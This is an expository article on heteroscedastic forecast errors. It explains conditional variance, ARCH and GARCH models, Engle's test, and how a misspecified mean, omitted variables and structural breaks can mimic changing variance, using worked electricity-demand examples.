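# Why the variance of forecast errors changes: wrong models, measurement error and mixed populations

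## Forecast errors and what constant variance means

A forecast error is the difference between an outcome and its forecast. Economists, utilities and manufacturers record their errors because the spread of past errors is the usual guide to how far off the next forecast may be. The standard measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The simplest practice is to compute one variance from all the past errors and use it for every new forecast. That works if the errors are homoscedastic, meaning that their variance is the same at every date and for every case. Errors whose variance differs between dates or cases are heteroscedastic.

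Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, called the constant forecast variance of traditional economic models an "implausible assumption". Engle's alternative, abbreviated ARCH, lets the variance depend on recent squared errors. It describes noise whose variance actually changes. But the spread of forecast errors can also change while the noise variance stays constant, because the forecaster's model has the wrong shape, the data contain mistakes, or the data mix groups that behave differently. The remedy depends on the cause. A forecaster using the wrong curve, for example, needs a better curve, because wider intervals would only hide the problem.

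### Errors, noise and residuals

The forecast error is y − f, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast. The *information set*, I, is everything the forecaster knows and may use when making the forecast, such as past outcomes, the calendar or a temperature reading. The *conditional mean*, m = E[y | I], is the average outcome over the occasions on which the forecaster would have exactly this information. The *conditional variance*, Var(y | I), is the average squared distance between y and m over the same occasions.

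The *noise*, or disturbance, is y − m, the part of the outcome that the true conditional mean does not account for. Nobody observes it, because nobody observes m. Forecasters instead have *residuals*, which are outcomes minus a model's fitted values, over the same data they used to fit the model. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* lists two differences between residuals and forecast errors. Forecast errors come from data not used to fit the model, and they may be for outcomes several steps ahead, whereas residuals compare each outcome with a one-step forecast.

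Most regressions use least squares, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. If the model has an intercept, the residuals must then sum to zero over the sample and have no correlation with any predictor, as OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* notes. Errors on new data need not have either property. The residuals within one part of the sample need not have them either. For example, residuals can be mostly positive on very hot days and mostly negative on mild ones and still sum to zero over the whole sample.

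*Evaluating forecast accuracy* also describes a forecast error as "the unpredictable part of an observation". Strictly, this is true only when f equals m. Otherwise, some of the error was predictable from I.

### Conditional and unconditional variance

The unconditional variance is the variance of y for someone who knows how the series behaves in the long run and nothing about the present. It is usually larger than the conditional one. Engle starts from the first-order autoregression

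yₜ = γyₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

in which each value is a fraction γ of the last one plus noise of variance σ². The conditional mean is γyₜ₋₁ and the unconditional mean is zero. The conditional variance is σ², the unconditional variance σ²/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the two variances are 1 and about 2.8, so yesterday's value is worth a good deal to the forecaster. It is worth the same amount every day, though. The conditional mean moves and the conditional variance does not.

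Suppose that demand for electricity has noise of variance 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on gusty days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common and come in no particular order. One forecaster receives a reliable wind report the evening before, and another does not. For the forecaster with the report, the error variance switches between 0.5 and 1.5. For the other, it is 1 every day, which is correct given what they know. The same series is heteroscedastic for one forecaster and homoscedastic for the other, so a claim that errors have constant variance is incomplete unless it specifies an information set.

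The report need not come from outside. In Engle's simplest ARCH model the series has mean zero, and its own last value does the job of the wind report:

Var(yₜ | I) = α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁².

If α₀ = α₁ = 0.5, the next value has variance 0.5 after a value of 0 and 2.5 after a value of 2, but the unconditional variance is α₀/(1 − α₁) = 1 at every date. In a survey of ARCH models, Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson conclude that conditioning on current information generally gives a much more accurate estimate of the uncertainty in an economic forecast.

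### Two identities

The first identity splits the expected squared error of any forecast that the forecaster computes from I:

E[(y − f)² | I] = Var(y | I) + (m − f)².

To derive it, we write the error as the noise (y − m) plus the gap (m − f), then square the sum. The average of (y − m)² is the conditional variance. The gap is fixed once I is known, so averaging leaves its square unchanged. The cross term averages to 2(m − f) times the average of y − m, which is zero by the definition of m.

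A forecast misses partly because the outcome varies randomly and partly because the forecast f differs from the conditional mean m. The second term is zero when f = m, so the conditional mean is the forecast with the smallest mean squared error. *Introduction to the Mathematical and Statistical Foundations of Econometrics* proves this for any outcome whose square has a finite mean, and forecasters commonly start from this result.

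Given I, a bad forecast gives the error a nonzero mean but does not raise its variance, because f and m are both fixed and subtracting a fixed number from y leaves its variance unchanged. But a forecaster who believes the model assumes that the mean is zero and treats the average squared error as a variance. If the noise variance is 1 everywhere and f differs from m by 2 on some days, the average squared error is 5 on those days and 1 on the rest, just as if the noise variance had risen to 5.

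The second identity is the law of total variance. Let z be something that affects the outcome and that the forecaster does not observe. Then

Var(y | I) = E[Var(y | I, z) | I] + Var(E[y | I, z] | I).

The first term on the right is the variance that would remain if the forecaster learned z, averaged over the values z might take. The second is the variance of the conditional mean as z changes. A forecaster who cannot see z has to treat both as noise. The proof repeats the earlier step, splitting the error from m into the difference between y and its mean given z and the difference between that mean and m. The cross term again averages to zero.

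In the wind example, z is the kind of day. For the forecaster without the report, the law gives a variance of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1, and the second term is zero because wind does not change the mean. If gusty days also raised expected demand by 1 and calm days lowered it by 1, the second term would add 1 and the total would be 2. Learning z lowers the variance on average, but not every time. In the original example, a forecaster who hears that tomorrow will be gusty is better informed, even though the variance rises from 1 to 1.5.

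An unobserved z makes forecast errors heteroscedastic when the variance it adds depends on something in I, for instance when z matters more on hot days than on mild ones. If z adds the same variance in every situation, the error variance is larger but still constant.

### The demand example

A utility forecasts daily electricity demand from temperature. Let x be standardised temperature: the reading minus its long-run mean, divided by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so that x = 2 is a very hot day and x = −2 a very cold one. Let y be demand relative to its own mean, and let the truth be

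y = x + 0.5(x² − 1) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and variance 1 at every temperature. The −1 in the bracket only keeps average demand at zero.

Expected demand is lowest, at −1, when x = −1. It rises to −0.5 on a very cold day and to 3.5 on a very hot one. This curve is invented, but real demand has a similar shape. The textbook section *Forecasting* plots real daily demand against maximum temperature and fits a quadratic like this one. The plot is U-shaped because people use heating on cold days and air conditioning on hot ones.

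If x has a normal distribution, the curve has variance 1.5, so by the law of total variance the unconditional variance of demand is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A utility that knows the true curve and the true temperature has forecast errors with variance 1 at every temperature, so by construction there is no heteroscedasticity. When the noise is also normal, an interval of 1.96 either side of the forecast will contain demand on 95% of days at any temperature.

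The utility could still find that its squared errors vary with temperature, even though the noise in the equation above never changes. It might fit a straight line to the curve, so that the gap m − f in the first identity depends on the temperature. It might use the wrong temperature, say from an airport some way from its customers or from a weather forecast. *Forecasting* warns that the usual intervals from a regression leave out any uncertainty in the forecasts of the predictors. Or the utility might pool households with factories, which respond to heat differently, so that the type of customer is an unobserved z.

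### How common changing variance is

Engle quotes the economist Stephen McNees, who followed the record of American forecasters through the 1970s and found that "large and small errors tend to cluster together". Part of this clustering arises because the forecasts overlap. McNees looked at year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter, so two consecutive forecasts have nine months in common, and one bad quarter affects four consecutive errors. Overlap cannot explain all of the clustering, since some clusters lasted well over a year.

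A later survey, *How large are economic forecast errors?* (McNees, 1992), again found that the size of errors depends crucially on the period, because some periods are very hard to predict and others fairly easy. By far the largest errors were sustained underestimates of accelerating inflation in 1973–75 and again in 1978–80. Noise with a large variance should produce big misses in both directions, so a long run of misses on one side looks more like a gap between m and f. This is only a hint, because a single shock can also make several overlapping forecasts miss in the same direction.

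*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) cites two earlier studies that detected heteroscedasticity in industrial demand. It attributes to *Dynamic "Planned" Safety Stocks in Supply Networks* (Kanet, Gorman and Stößlein, 2010) the finding that more than 80% of the industries analysed in the United States were heteroscedastic. It attributes to *Time-Phased Safety Stocks Planning and its Financial Impacts* (Stößlein, Kanet and colleagues, 2014) a figure of 85% for monthly series from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The 2014 study analysed new industrial orders in the five largest European economies from 1985 onwards and called heteroscedastic demand "pervasive" there.

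The two figures agree well, but they are not independent, since Kanet, Gorman and Stößlein worked on both studies. They also describe whole industries, and a single firm's products may look different. In the consumer-goods company that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues examined, the relation between forecast size and error variance differed from product to product, and adjusting for it improved service mainly where the relation was strong. A count of heteroscedastic series also does not identify causes, since a series could be among the 85% because its noise changes or because the model of its mean was poor.

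### What goes wrong when forecasters ignore it

When a record mixes calm and turbulent periods, a single variance estimated from all of it makes forecast intervals too wide in the calm periods and too narrow in the turbulent ones. Manufacturers have the same problem with safety stock, the inventory they hold in case demand exceeds the forecast. The classical rule sets it at Zσ√L, where Z reflects the level of service the firm wants, σ is the standard deviation of weekly forecast errors and L is the number of weeks a new delivery takes. If the firm uses one σ for the whole year, it pays for stock it does not need in quiet months and runs short in volatile ones.

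The fault is easy to miss because average coverage can look fine. The forecaster without a wind report uses ±1.96 every day as a 95% interval. If the noise is normal on each kind of day, the interval contains the outcome on 99.4% of calm days and 89% of gusty ones. Coverage over the year is 94%, close enough to the target to satisfy most checks, but the miss rate on gusty days is nearly twenty times the rate on calm ones. Christoffersen (1998) criticized this practice in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, writing that most of the literature assumed homoscedastic errors "even when this is clearly violated" and then tested only whether intervals had the right coverage overall.

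Engle fitted a constant-variance regression to quarterly British inflation from 1958 to 1977 and counted the residuals more than one standard deviation from zero. There were 6 in the 1960s, against an expected 12, and 13 in the 1970s, against an expected 9. With only about thirty quarters in the second group, chance alone could move the count by two or three, so the excess in the 1970s is weak evidence by itself that the variance had risen. The largest residuals are harder to attribute to chance. Five exceeded two standard deviations, against three or four expected in the whole sample, and all five fell between the start of 1974 and the middle of 1976.

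Forecasts by institutions have the same weakness. *Modeling time varying uncertainty of multiple horizon forecast errors*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examines errors in projections from the Federal Reserve and from surveys of professional forecasters. It reports that the size of forecast errors varies greatly over time, and cites earlier research that found that modelling this variation significantly improves density forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome.

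## Variance that changes although the model is right

The variance of forecast errors can change even when the model has the right form, the data are accurate and the population is uniform. Even if the noise variance is constant, the forecaster has to estimate the model from a limited sample and may have to forecast several steps ahead, and both affect the error variance. In many series the noise variance also changes with the size of the quantity, with the hour or season, or after recent shocks.

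### Estimation error

Suppose that demand really is a straight-line function of temperature, with noise of constant variance σ², and that the utility estimates the line by least squares from n days. On a new day, the forecast error is that day's noise plus the gap between the true line and the estimated one. The new noise is independent of the old data, so the variances of the two parts add up. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a set of course notes, derives the total in this way:

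Var(y − f) = σ²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

where x̄ is the mean temperature in the sample and Sxx is the sum of squared distances from that mean. The 1 is the new day's noise, 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from x̄. With n = 20, Sxx = 20 and σ² = 1, the variance is 1.05 at the mean temperature and 1.5 at x = 3, if x̄ = 0. In practice the utility has to replace σ² with an estimate, s², from the residuals.

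The formula averages over all the samples the utility might have drawn. Given the sample it has, the estimated line is fixed, and its distance from the true line is a gap m − f as in the first identity.

Unlike forecast errors, residuals have smaller variance at extreme x, because least squares fits the line closely to points there. The variance of a residual is σ²(1 − 1/n − (x − x̄)²/Sxx). If one of the 20 days had x = 3, its residual would have variance 0.5, a third of the variance of a forecast error at the same temperature.

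The effect on forecasts is often small. Penn State's example is a regression of skin-cancer mortality on latitude in 49 American states. The 95% interval for the mean death rate widens from 11 deaths per 10 million at 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude, to 30 at 28 degrees. The interval for a single new location widens only from 78 to 82, because most of its width comes from noise. The estimation terms approach zero as the sample grows (University of Wisconsin course notes). Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, considers them less important than doubts about the form of the model, but warns that they can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially if the model has many parameters and the horizon is long.

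Forecasters also commonly treat the estimated coefficients of an autoregression as known, which makes the prediction intervals too short. *Improved frequentist prediction intervals for autoregressive models by simulation* (Helske and Nyblom, 2015) reports simulations in which formulas borrowed from ordinary regression brought the coverage of one-step intervals very close to the stated level.

### Forecast horizon

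Take the autoregression yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + εₜ again, with noise of variance 1 and a known coefficient. One step ahead, the forecast misses only the next shock, so the error variance is 1. Two steps ahead, the error is εₜ₊₂ + 0.8εₜ₊₁, with variance 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. A third step adds 0.8⁴, which makes 2.05. For h steps and a coefficient γ, the University of Western Ontario's *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* gives the variance as

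σ²(1 − γ²ʰ)/(1 − γ²).

The limit is 2.78, the unconditional variance, because today's value doesn't help forecast the distant future. Here the variance is within 1% of the limit after eleven steps, but other models can take much longer. In a MathWorks example with coefficients of 0.7 on the last value and 0.25 on the value twelve steps back, the variance is still about 1% below its limit after 150 steps.

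In some models, the variance of forecast errors grows without limit as the forecast looks further ahead. Simple exponential smoothing corrects its forecast by a fraction λ of the latest error, and Chatfield gives its error variance h steps ahead as 1 + (h − 1)λ² times the one-step variance. With λ = 0.5, the variance twelve steps ahead is 3.75 times the one-step variance.

These variances are the same at every date for any one horizon, but a record that mixes horizons will look heteroscedastic. If an economist forecasts the current year's inflation every month, the horizon shrinks from twelve months to one, so the errors tend to get smaller from January to December and jump in size the next January. Comparing only errors with the same horizon removes this pattern.

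### Noise that grows with the level

Counts are the simplest case of noise whose variance really changes. If customers arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number arriving in an hour has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is 2 for a shop that expects 4 customers an hour and 10 for a shop that expects 100. Forecast errors for the busier shop are therefore typically larger in number of customers but smaller as a percentage.

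For prices and revenues, it is often more natural to assume that percentage errors have a constant spread, so that the standard deviation is proportional to the level. *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data* notes that a linear model for the logarithm of a series implies proportional errors. Forecasters can also build the assumption into exponential smoothing directly. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives two versions of the simplest model:

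y = ℓ + ε (additive errors) and y = ℓ(1 + ε) (multiplicative errors),

where ℓ is the level estimated one period earlier. With multiplicative errors the forecast error is ℓε, which has variance ℓ²σ². If σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 when the level is 100 and 40 when it is 400. The two versions produce identical point forecasts if they use the same smoothing parameter, so the accuracy of those forecasts cannot show which is right. A forecaster has to compare the size of the errors at high and low levels.

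Many series may lie between the two. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, let the scale of the errors be

σf^τ + ξ,

where f is the forecast, ξ is a minimum scale and τ is usually between 0 and 1. If ξ is negligible and the forecast rises a hundredfold, the errors stay the same size with τ = 0, grow tenfold with τ = 0.5 (as for Poisson counts) and grow a hundredfold with τ = 1.

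Smyl and colleagues write that volatility is seldom proportional to the level, and illustrate this with the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing business. The changes from quarter to quarter grew over time, but more slowly than revenue. This is weak evidence about noise, because much of the change in a fast-growing company's revenue is growth that a good model would predict. The wider family of models did very well on the M3 competition data, a standard set for comparing forecasting methods, but these models also had a new trend and fat-tailed errors, so the result does not isolate the value of τ.

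### Daily cycles, seasons and weather

Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a forecast of zero for midnight is exact. At noon, clouds can remove much of the output. If output equals the clear-sky output times a random cloud factor with the same distribution all day, an hour with half of noon's clear-sky output has a quarter of noon's variance. Similarly, if the number of vehicles passing a point is roughly Poisson, its variance is highest in the rush hour, when its mean is highest.

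Seasonal models can reproduce such patterns. Chatfield describes the multiplicative Holt-Winters method, a form of exponential smoothing that multiplies the level by a seasonal factor. Its intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak, so a forecast for a quiet month can have a narrower interval than one for an earlier, busier month.

*ARCH Models* (Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson, 1994) describes predictable changes in the volatility, or spread, of financial returns. Volatility is higher at the open and close of trading than in the middle of the day, and it rises around company earnings announcements. The return from Friday's close to Monday's has much less than three times the variance of a single weekday's return, the ratio expected if news arrived at a constant rate. French and Roll, cited in the survey, found that American stocks in 1963–82 were on average 70 times more volatile per hour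 when the market was open than when it was closed.

A forecaster can handle cycles like these by making the variance a function of the time of day or the date. Changes caused by weather are harder to handle because storms do not come at regular times. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, give the example of wind power, where output is stable in calm weather and fluctuates sharply in storms, which last for many consecutive readings. They object that many machine-learning forecasters either assume a constant variance or estimate one separately for each future step. Their own forecaster has a recurrent component that carries a summary of recent volatility into the forecast period and updates it at each step.

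Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiffPTS*, start from a location-scale model,

Y = f(X) + √g(X) · η,

where X is the recent history, f gives the mean, g gives the variance and η is standard normal noise. They then train f and g together with the rest of a diffusion model, which generates forecasts by gradually removing noise from random numbers. An earlier diffusion forecaster had learned g from the variance of the outcomes within a sliding window, and on data from an electricity transformer it overestimated the uncertainty. A likely reason is that the variance within a window includes movements in the mean as well as noise, as in the law of total variance.

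Both papers report gains on nine benchmarks. Ye and colleagues cut the mean squared error by more than 16% on average relative to earlier diffusion forecasters. Their mean forecasts therefore improved too, so better variances cannot account for the whole gain. Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because adding their volatility component to three other kinds of forecaster consistently improved results on the datasets they chose for this test.

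### ARCH

Let eₜ be the noise and hₜ its variance given the past. Engle's simplest ARCH model is then

eₜ = √hₜ · zₜ, hₜ = α₀ + α₁eₜ₋₁²,

where the zₜ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With α₀ = α₁ = 0.5, the unconditional variance is 1, as before. An error of 3 raises the next period's variance to 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. The expected variance is then 3 in the following period, 2 in the one after that and 1.5 in the next, so the excess over 1 halves each time.

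The errors are uncorrelated, because eₜ has mean zero whatever happened before. Past errors therefore say nothing about whether the next one will be positive or negative, but they do help to predict its size. Bollerslev and colleagues show this by rewriting the model in terms of squares:

eₜ² = α₀ + α₁eₜ₋₁² + vₜ,

where vₜ = eₜ² − hₜ has mean zero given the past. This is an autoregression for the squared errors. In the example, squares one period apart have a correlation of 0.5, and squares two periods apart have a correlation of 0.25.

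The model also produces more extreme errors than a normal distribution would, even though each zₜ is normal. The usual measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors divided by their squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Let K be the average of eₜ⁴, which equals the kurtosis here because the variance is 1. Given hₜ, eₜ⁴ averages 3hₜ², and hₜ² = (0.5 + 0.5eₜ₋₁²)² averages 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25K. So K = 3(0.75 + 0.25K), which gives K = 9. In general, the kurtosis is 3(1 − α₁²)/(1 − 3α₁²) when 3α₁² is below 1. At α₁ = 0.6 the kurtosis is infinite, although the variance is finite.

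Correlation between the squared errors is a better sign of changing variance than high kurtosis, which noise with a constant variance can also have.

In a model of British inflation, Engle let the variance depend on the last four squared errors, with weights declining from 0.4 to 0.1. The estimated standard deviation of the one-quarter forecast averaged about 0.6% in the last four years of the 1960s and 1.5% from 1974 onwards. Three residuals were larger than two standard deviations under this model, compared with five under a constant variance, and the three were much more spread out in time. Engle made this comparison on the data used to fit the model, so it shows that the model describes the period well but is weaker evidence about new forecasts.

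### GARCH and stochastic volatility

ARCH models often need many lags. Bollerslev (2022), in *The Story of GARCH*, recalls working on this problem as Engle's research assistant in the mid-1980s, when a visitor, the econometrician David Hendry, asked whether the variance might follow a more general kind of model. Bollerslev programmed one the next day. The simplest version of generalized ARCH, or GARCH, adds the current variance to the equation:

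hₜ₊₁ = ω + αeₜ² + βhₜ.

Since hₜ itself depends on earlier squared errors, the next variance depends on all of them, with weights α, αβ, αβ² and so on.

*GARCH 101* (Engle, 2001) describes the formula as a weighted average of the long-run variance, the variance forecast for today and today's squared error. Suppose that a stock index has a long-run daily standard deviation of 1%, that yesterday's forecast of today's standard deviation was 2%, and that today's return was 3% away from its expected value. With weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, which Engle considers typical of daily data, the variance forecast for tomorrow is 0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 9 = 4.34, which gives a standard deviation of 2.08%.

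Engle also fitted the model to ten years of daily returns on a portfolio of American shares and bonds. The estimates of α and β add up to 0.982, so when the variance is above its long-run level, the gap takes about 38 trading days to halve. The correlation between squared returns was 0.21 for returns one day apart and 0.08 for returns fifteen days apart. After Engle divided each return by its estimated standard deviation, the correlations between the squares were close to zero.

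Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, including some that allow for stock markets becoming more volatile after falls than after rises. Bollerslev writes that the simple version has nonetheless proved surprisingly hard to beat on new data. Most applications are in finance, but researchers have also used GARCH for rainfall, drought and mortality rates.

In ARCH and GARCH, anyone who knows the coefficients and the past errors can calculate the next variance exactly. In a stochastic volatility model, the variance also has random shocks of its own. A common version is

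log hₜ = μ + φ(log hₜ₋₁ − μ) + uₜ,

where uₜ is a normal shock that nobody observes. The forecaster can only estimate hₜ from the outcomes so far, which makes the model harder to fit. If zₜ is again standard normal and independent of the variance, the kurtosis is 3 times the exponential of the unconditional variance of log hₜ. It equals 9 when that variance is about 1.1, so this model can have exactly the same kurtosis as the ARCH example.

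### Engle's test for ARCH

Engle's Lagrange multiplier test checks for ARCH without requiring the forecaster to fit an ARCH model. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model of the mean by least squares and save the residuals.
2. Square the residuals, and regress each square on a constant and the previous p squares.
3. Multiply the R² of this second regression, the share of the variation in the squares that it explains, by the number of observations, T.
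4. Compare TR² with a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the critical value is 3.84 for one lag and 9.49 for four.

If the variance is constant, past squared errors don't help predict the next one, and R² should be close to zero. In a long record from the ARCH example, R² would be about 0.25. With 100 observations, the statistic would be 25, far above 3.84.

Even here, where the last error completely determines the variance, R² is only 0.25, because a single squared error is a very noisy measure of the variance. Bollerslev recalls that many researchers distrusted GARCH in the 1990s because its forecasts explained almost none of the variation in squared daily returns. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) replaced each squared daily return with a much more accurate measure, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, and R² rose to as much as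 0.50.

The test's result can depend on the number of lags. For British inflation, the test was not significant with one lag, but with four lags the statistic was 15.2. If the variance were constant, the statistic would be that large less than once in 200 tests.

The test can detect only changes in variance that are related to recent squared errors. In the earlier wind example, calm and gusty days came in no particular order, so the squared errors would be uncorrelated and the test would usually miss the change. Regressing the squared residuals on the wind report would reveal the difference in variance between calm and gusty days. A fixed daily cycle in the variance can make neighbouring squared errors similar and lead the test to reject constant variance, even if past errors have no effect on the variance.

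The test also assumes that the model of the mean is correct, with noise that is normal and uncorrelated over time. Bollerslev and colleagues warn that an omitted variable, or a curved relationship modeled as a straight line, can also lead the test to reject constant variance. Engle therefore checked the inflation equation before testing for ARCH. The residuals showed no significant correlation over six quarters, and a regression with many more lags of prices and wages did not fit significantly better. But a separate test of leaving out six lags of wages was just significant at the 5% level, so some doubt about the model of the mean remained.

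## A wrong model of the mean

Engle had good reason to check the inflation equation before testing for ARCH, because a wrong model of the mean can make a constant noise variance appear to change. Misspecification covers two faults with different effects. A model with the wrong shape errs in a predictable direction, which the forecaster could correct with data already at hand. A model that leaves out a variable may be the best available to a forecaster who has no record of that variable, and the variance of its errors can then really change.

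### The wrong shape

Let b(x) = m(x) − f(x) be the gap between the true conditional mean and the fitted model when the predictor equals x. If the noise has variance σ² everywhere and the sample is long enough for estimation error to be negligible, the first identity gives

average squared residual at x = σ² + b(x)².

Suppose that the utility's demand follows y = x + 0.5(x² − 1) + noise, but the utility fits a straight line. When x has a standard normal distribution, x² − 1 is uncorrelated with x, so least squares on a long record gives the line y = x and leaves the curved term, 0.5(x² − 1), in the residuals.

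| Temperature x | Expected demand | Straight line | Gap | Average squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

The noise variance is 1 in every row. An analyst who plots squared residuals against temperature, and assumes that the residuals have mean zero at every temperature, will conclude that demand is about three times as variable on very hot and very cold days as on ordinary ones.

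The average squared residual over all days is 1.5. A utility that treats this as a constant variance will use intervals of ±2.4. On days with x = 2, such an interval contains demand only 82% of the time, and when demand falls outside the interval, it is almost always above it. If the utility instead let the variance depend on temperature, it would use 3.25 at x = 2. The interval would then widen to ±3.5 and contain demand 98% of the time, but it would be 80% wider than the ±1.96 interval required with the right curve, and its centre would still be 1.5 too low.

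### An omitted variable

Now suppose that the utility has the right curve for temperature, but that demand also depends on humidity, z, which it does not measure:

y = m(x) + gz + noise.

If the noise is independent of humidity, the law of total variance gives, at temperature x and date t,

Var(y | x, t) = σ² + g²Var(z | x, t).

With g = 1, σ² = 1 and a humidity variance of 0.2 in winter and 1.5 in summer, the error variance is 1.2 in winter and 2.5 in summer. A competitor with a humidity gauge would have an error variance of 1 all year. The utility has no gauge, so the seasonal change in its error variance is real, and using the thermometer better won't remove it.

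Omitting z can also affect the mean. If hot days tend to be humid, with average humidity of 0.5x at temperature x, the fitted slope on temperature rises by 0.5g. This slope is a misleading estimate of how heat alone affects demand, but it is the right one for forecasting when humidity is unknown. A slow rise in average humidity over the years is more harmful, because a model with no term for time will forecast too low in some years and too high in others. The resulting gap is like the one a wrong curve produces.

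When a regression leaves out a predictor, how often a test for ARCH wrongly rejects constant variance depends on the kind of predictor. In *Testing for ARCH-GARCH Errors in a Mis-specified Regression*, Giles, Giles and Wong (1992) simulated data with constant noise variance and two predictors, left one predictor out of the regression, and tested for ARCH with two lags. The test had a nominal size of 10%, so it should reject in about 10% of samples when the variance is constant and the model is right. In the most severe cases, the effect of the missing predictor was about ten times its standard error. When that predictor had a constant spread and almost no correlation over time, the test rejected in about 6% of samples of 100 observations. When it was a time trend, the test rejected in 22% to 45% of samples, depending on the predictor that remained. A missing trend leaves large residuals at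 both ends of the sample and small ones in the middle, so neighbouring squared residuals tend to be alike.

A missing predictor can also hide ARCH. In data with an ARCH coefficient of 0.3, the one-lag version of the test detected ARCH in 59% of samples when Giles and colleagues fitted the full model, but in only 22% when they left out the predictor with constant spread, because the extra variance made the changes in the noise harder to detect.

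### How a wrong curve imitates ARCH

Temperature is similar from one day to the next, and so is any gap that depends on it. Let x follow a normal autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and unconditional variance 1, and let the utility use its straight line. Each squared residual is

(noise + b)² = noise² + 2b × noise + b².

The noise on one day is independent of the noise and temperature on other days, so only the b² terms make neighbouring squared residuals correlated. For normal x, the covariance of neighbouring values of b² is 1.89 and the variance of a squared residual is 7.5, so the lag-one correlation of the squared residuals is 0.25. An ARCH model with α₁ = 0.25 would give the same lag-one correlation.

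The R² of the ARCH test with one lag is the square of this correlation, about 0.064. With 200 observations, the test statistic is about 12.8, against a critical value of 3.84. If the residuals were pure noise with constant variance, fewer than one in 2,000 tests would give a statistic that large. The kurtosis of the residuals is 4.3, above the value of 3 for a normal distribution, which is also consistent with ARCH.

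However, the residuals themselves have a correlation of 0.21 from one day to the next, because the gap tends to keep its sign. In 200 observations of uncorrelated noise with constant variance, the estimated correlation would usually lie within 0.14 of zero. Pure ARCH errors are uncorrelated, so correlation in the residuals suggests that the model of the mean is wrong. Engle noticed that the forecast errors McNees had collected showed some correlation during the episodes of large variance, though overlap between the forecasts could also produce it.

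In the same 1982 paper, Engle offered misspecification as one interpretation of the ARCH model. A regression with ARCH errors might approximate a more complicated regression whose errors are not ARCH, and an ARCH effect would then be evidence of omitted variables or structural change. He thought the ARCH model might still be better than assuming constant variance, but that finding the missing variable or the nature of the change would be better still.

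Lumsdaine and Ng (1998), in *Testing for ARCH in the Presence of a Possibly Misspecified Conditional Mean*, showed that omitted variables, structural change and unstable parameters make the ARCH test reject constant variance too often. As a partial remedy, they proposed adding past recursive residuals, or transformations of them, to the regression. A recursive residual is the error in predicting an observation from a model fitted only to earlier observations. Adding these residuals can capture some of what the model left out.

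### Breaks, drifting coefficients and missing lags

Suppose the mean of a series rises by 2 a quarter of the way through the sample, while the noise variance stays at 1. A forecaster who fits a single mean will estimate it at 1.5 above the old mean and 0.5 below the new one. The average squared residual is 3.25 before the break and 1.25 after it, so the series appears to become less volatile. With 200 observations, the ARCH statistic is about 3.4 with one lag, just short of significance at the 5% level. With four lags it is about 9.8, just above the critical value of 9.49.

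If the same rise happens exactly halfway through, the fitted mean is 1 away from the truth throughout. The average squared residual is 2 in both halves, so the variance does not appear to change. Recursive residuals, however, are measured from the forecaster's running mean, which is right until the break, then 2 too low, and catches up slowly as new observations arrive. The squared recursive residuals therefore jump at the break wherever it falls.

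Both patterns appear in simulations by Perron and Yamamoto (2019), in *Pitfalls of Two-Step Testing for Changes in the Error Variance and Coefficients*. They shifted the mean partway through a series of 100 observations, kept the noise variance constant and applied two tests for a change in variance. One test compares the running total of squared recursive residuals with the straight line it should follow if the variance is constant. As the shift in the mean grew, this test's rate of false rejections rose quickly towards 100%, whether the break came early, in the middle or late. The other test looks for a change in the average absolute size of ordinary residuals. It also rejected far too often when the break was early or late, but too rarely when the break was in the middle.

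Coefficients can also drift. If the true response to temperature x is βₜ and the forecaster uses a fixed β, the forecast mean is off by (βₜ − β)x. Suppose the response rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the sample, the fixed estimate is 1 and the noise variance is 1. On days with x = 2, the average squared residual is then 2 at the start, 1 in the middle and 2 at the end. On days with x = 0, it is 1 throughout because the coefficient has no effect. Drift therefore makes the apparent variance depend on both the date and the predictor.

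A wrong model of the mean can have a modest effect on the ARCH test. In *Robust tests for ARCH in the presence of a misspecified conditional mean*, Maki and Ota (2019) simulated a series whose coefficient on its previous value switched between 0.7 and 0.3, staying at each for 50 periods on average. When they fitted a model with fixed coefficients, a nominal 5% test rejected constant variance in 7.6% of samples of 250 observations and 10.8% of samples of 500.

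Time-series models may also have too few lags. Maki and Ota simulated

yₜ = 0.7yₜ₋₁ − 0.5yₜ₋₂ + noise

with constant noise, and fitted an autoregression with one lag. The nominal 5% test rejected in 12.7% of samples of 250 and 21.3% of samples of 500. With the second lag included, it rejected in about 4% at both lengths. An unnecessary lag in the autoregression did no harm.

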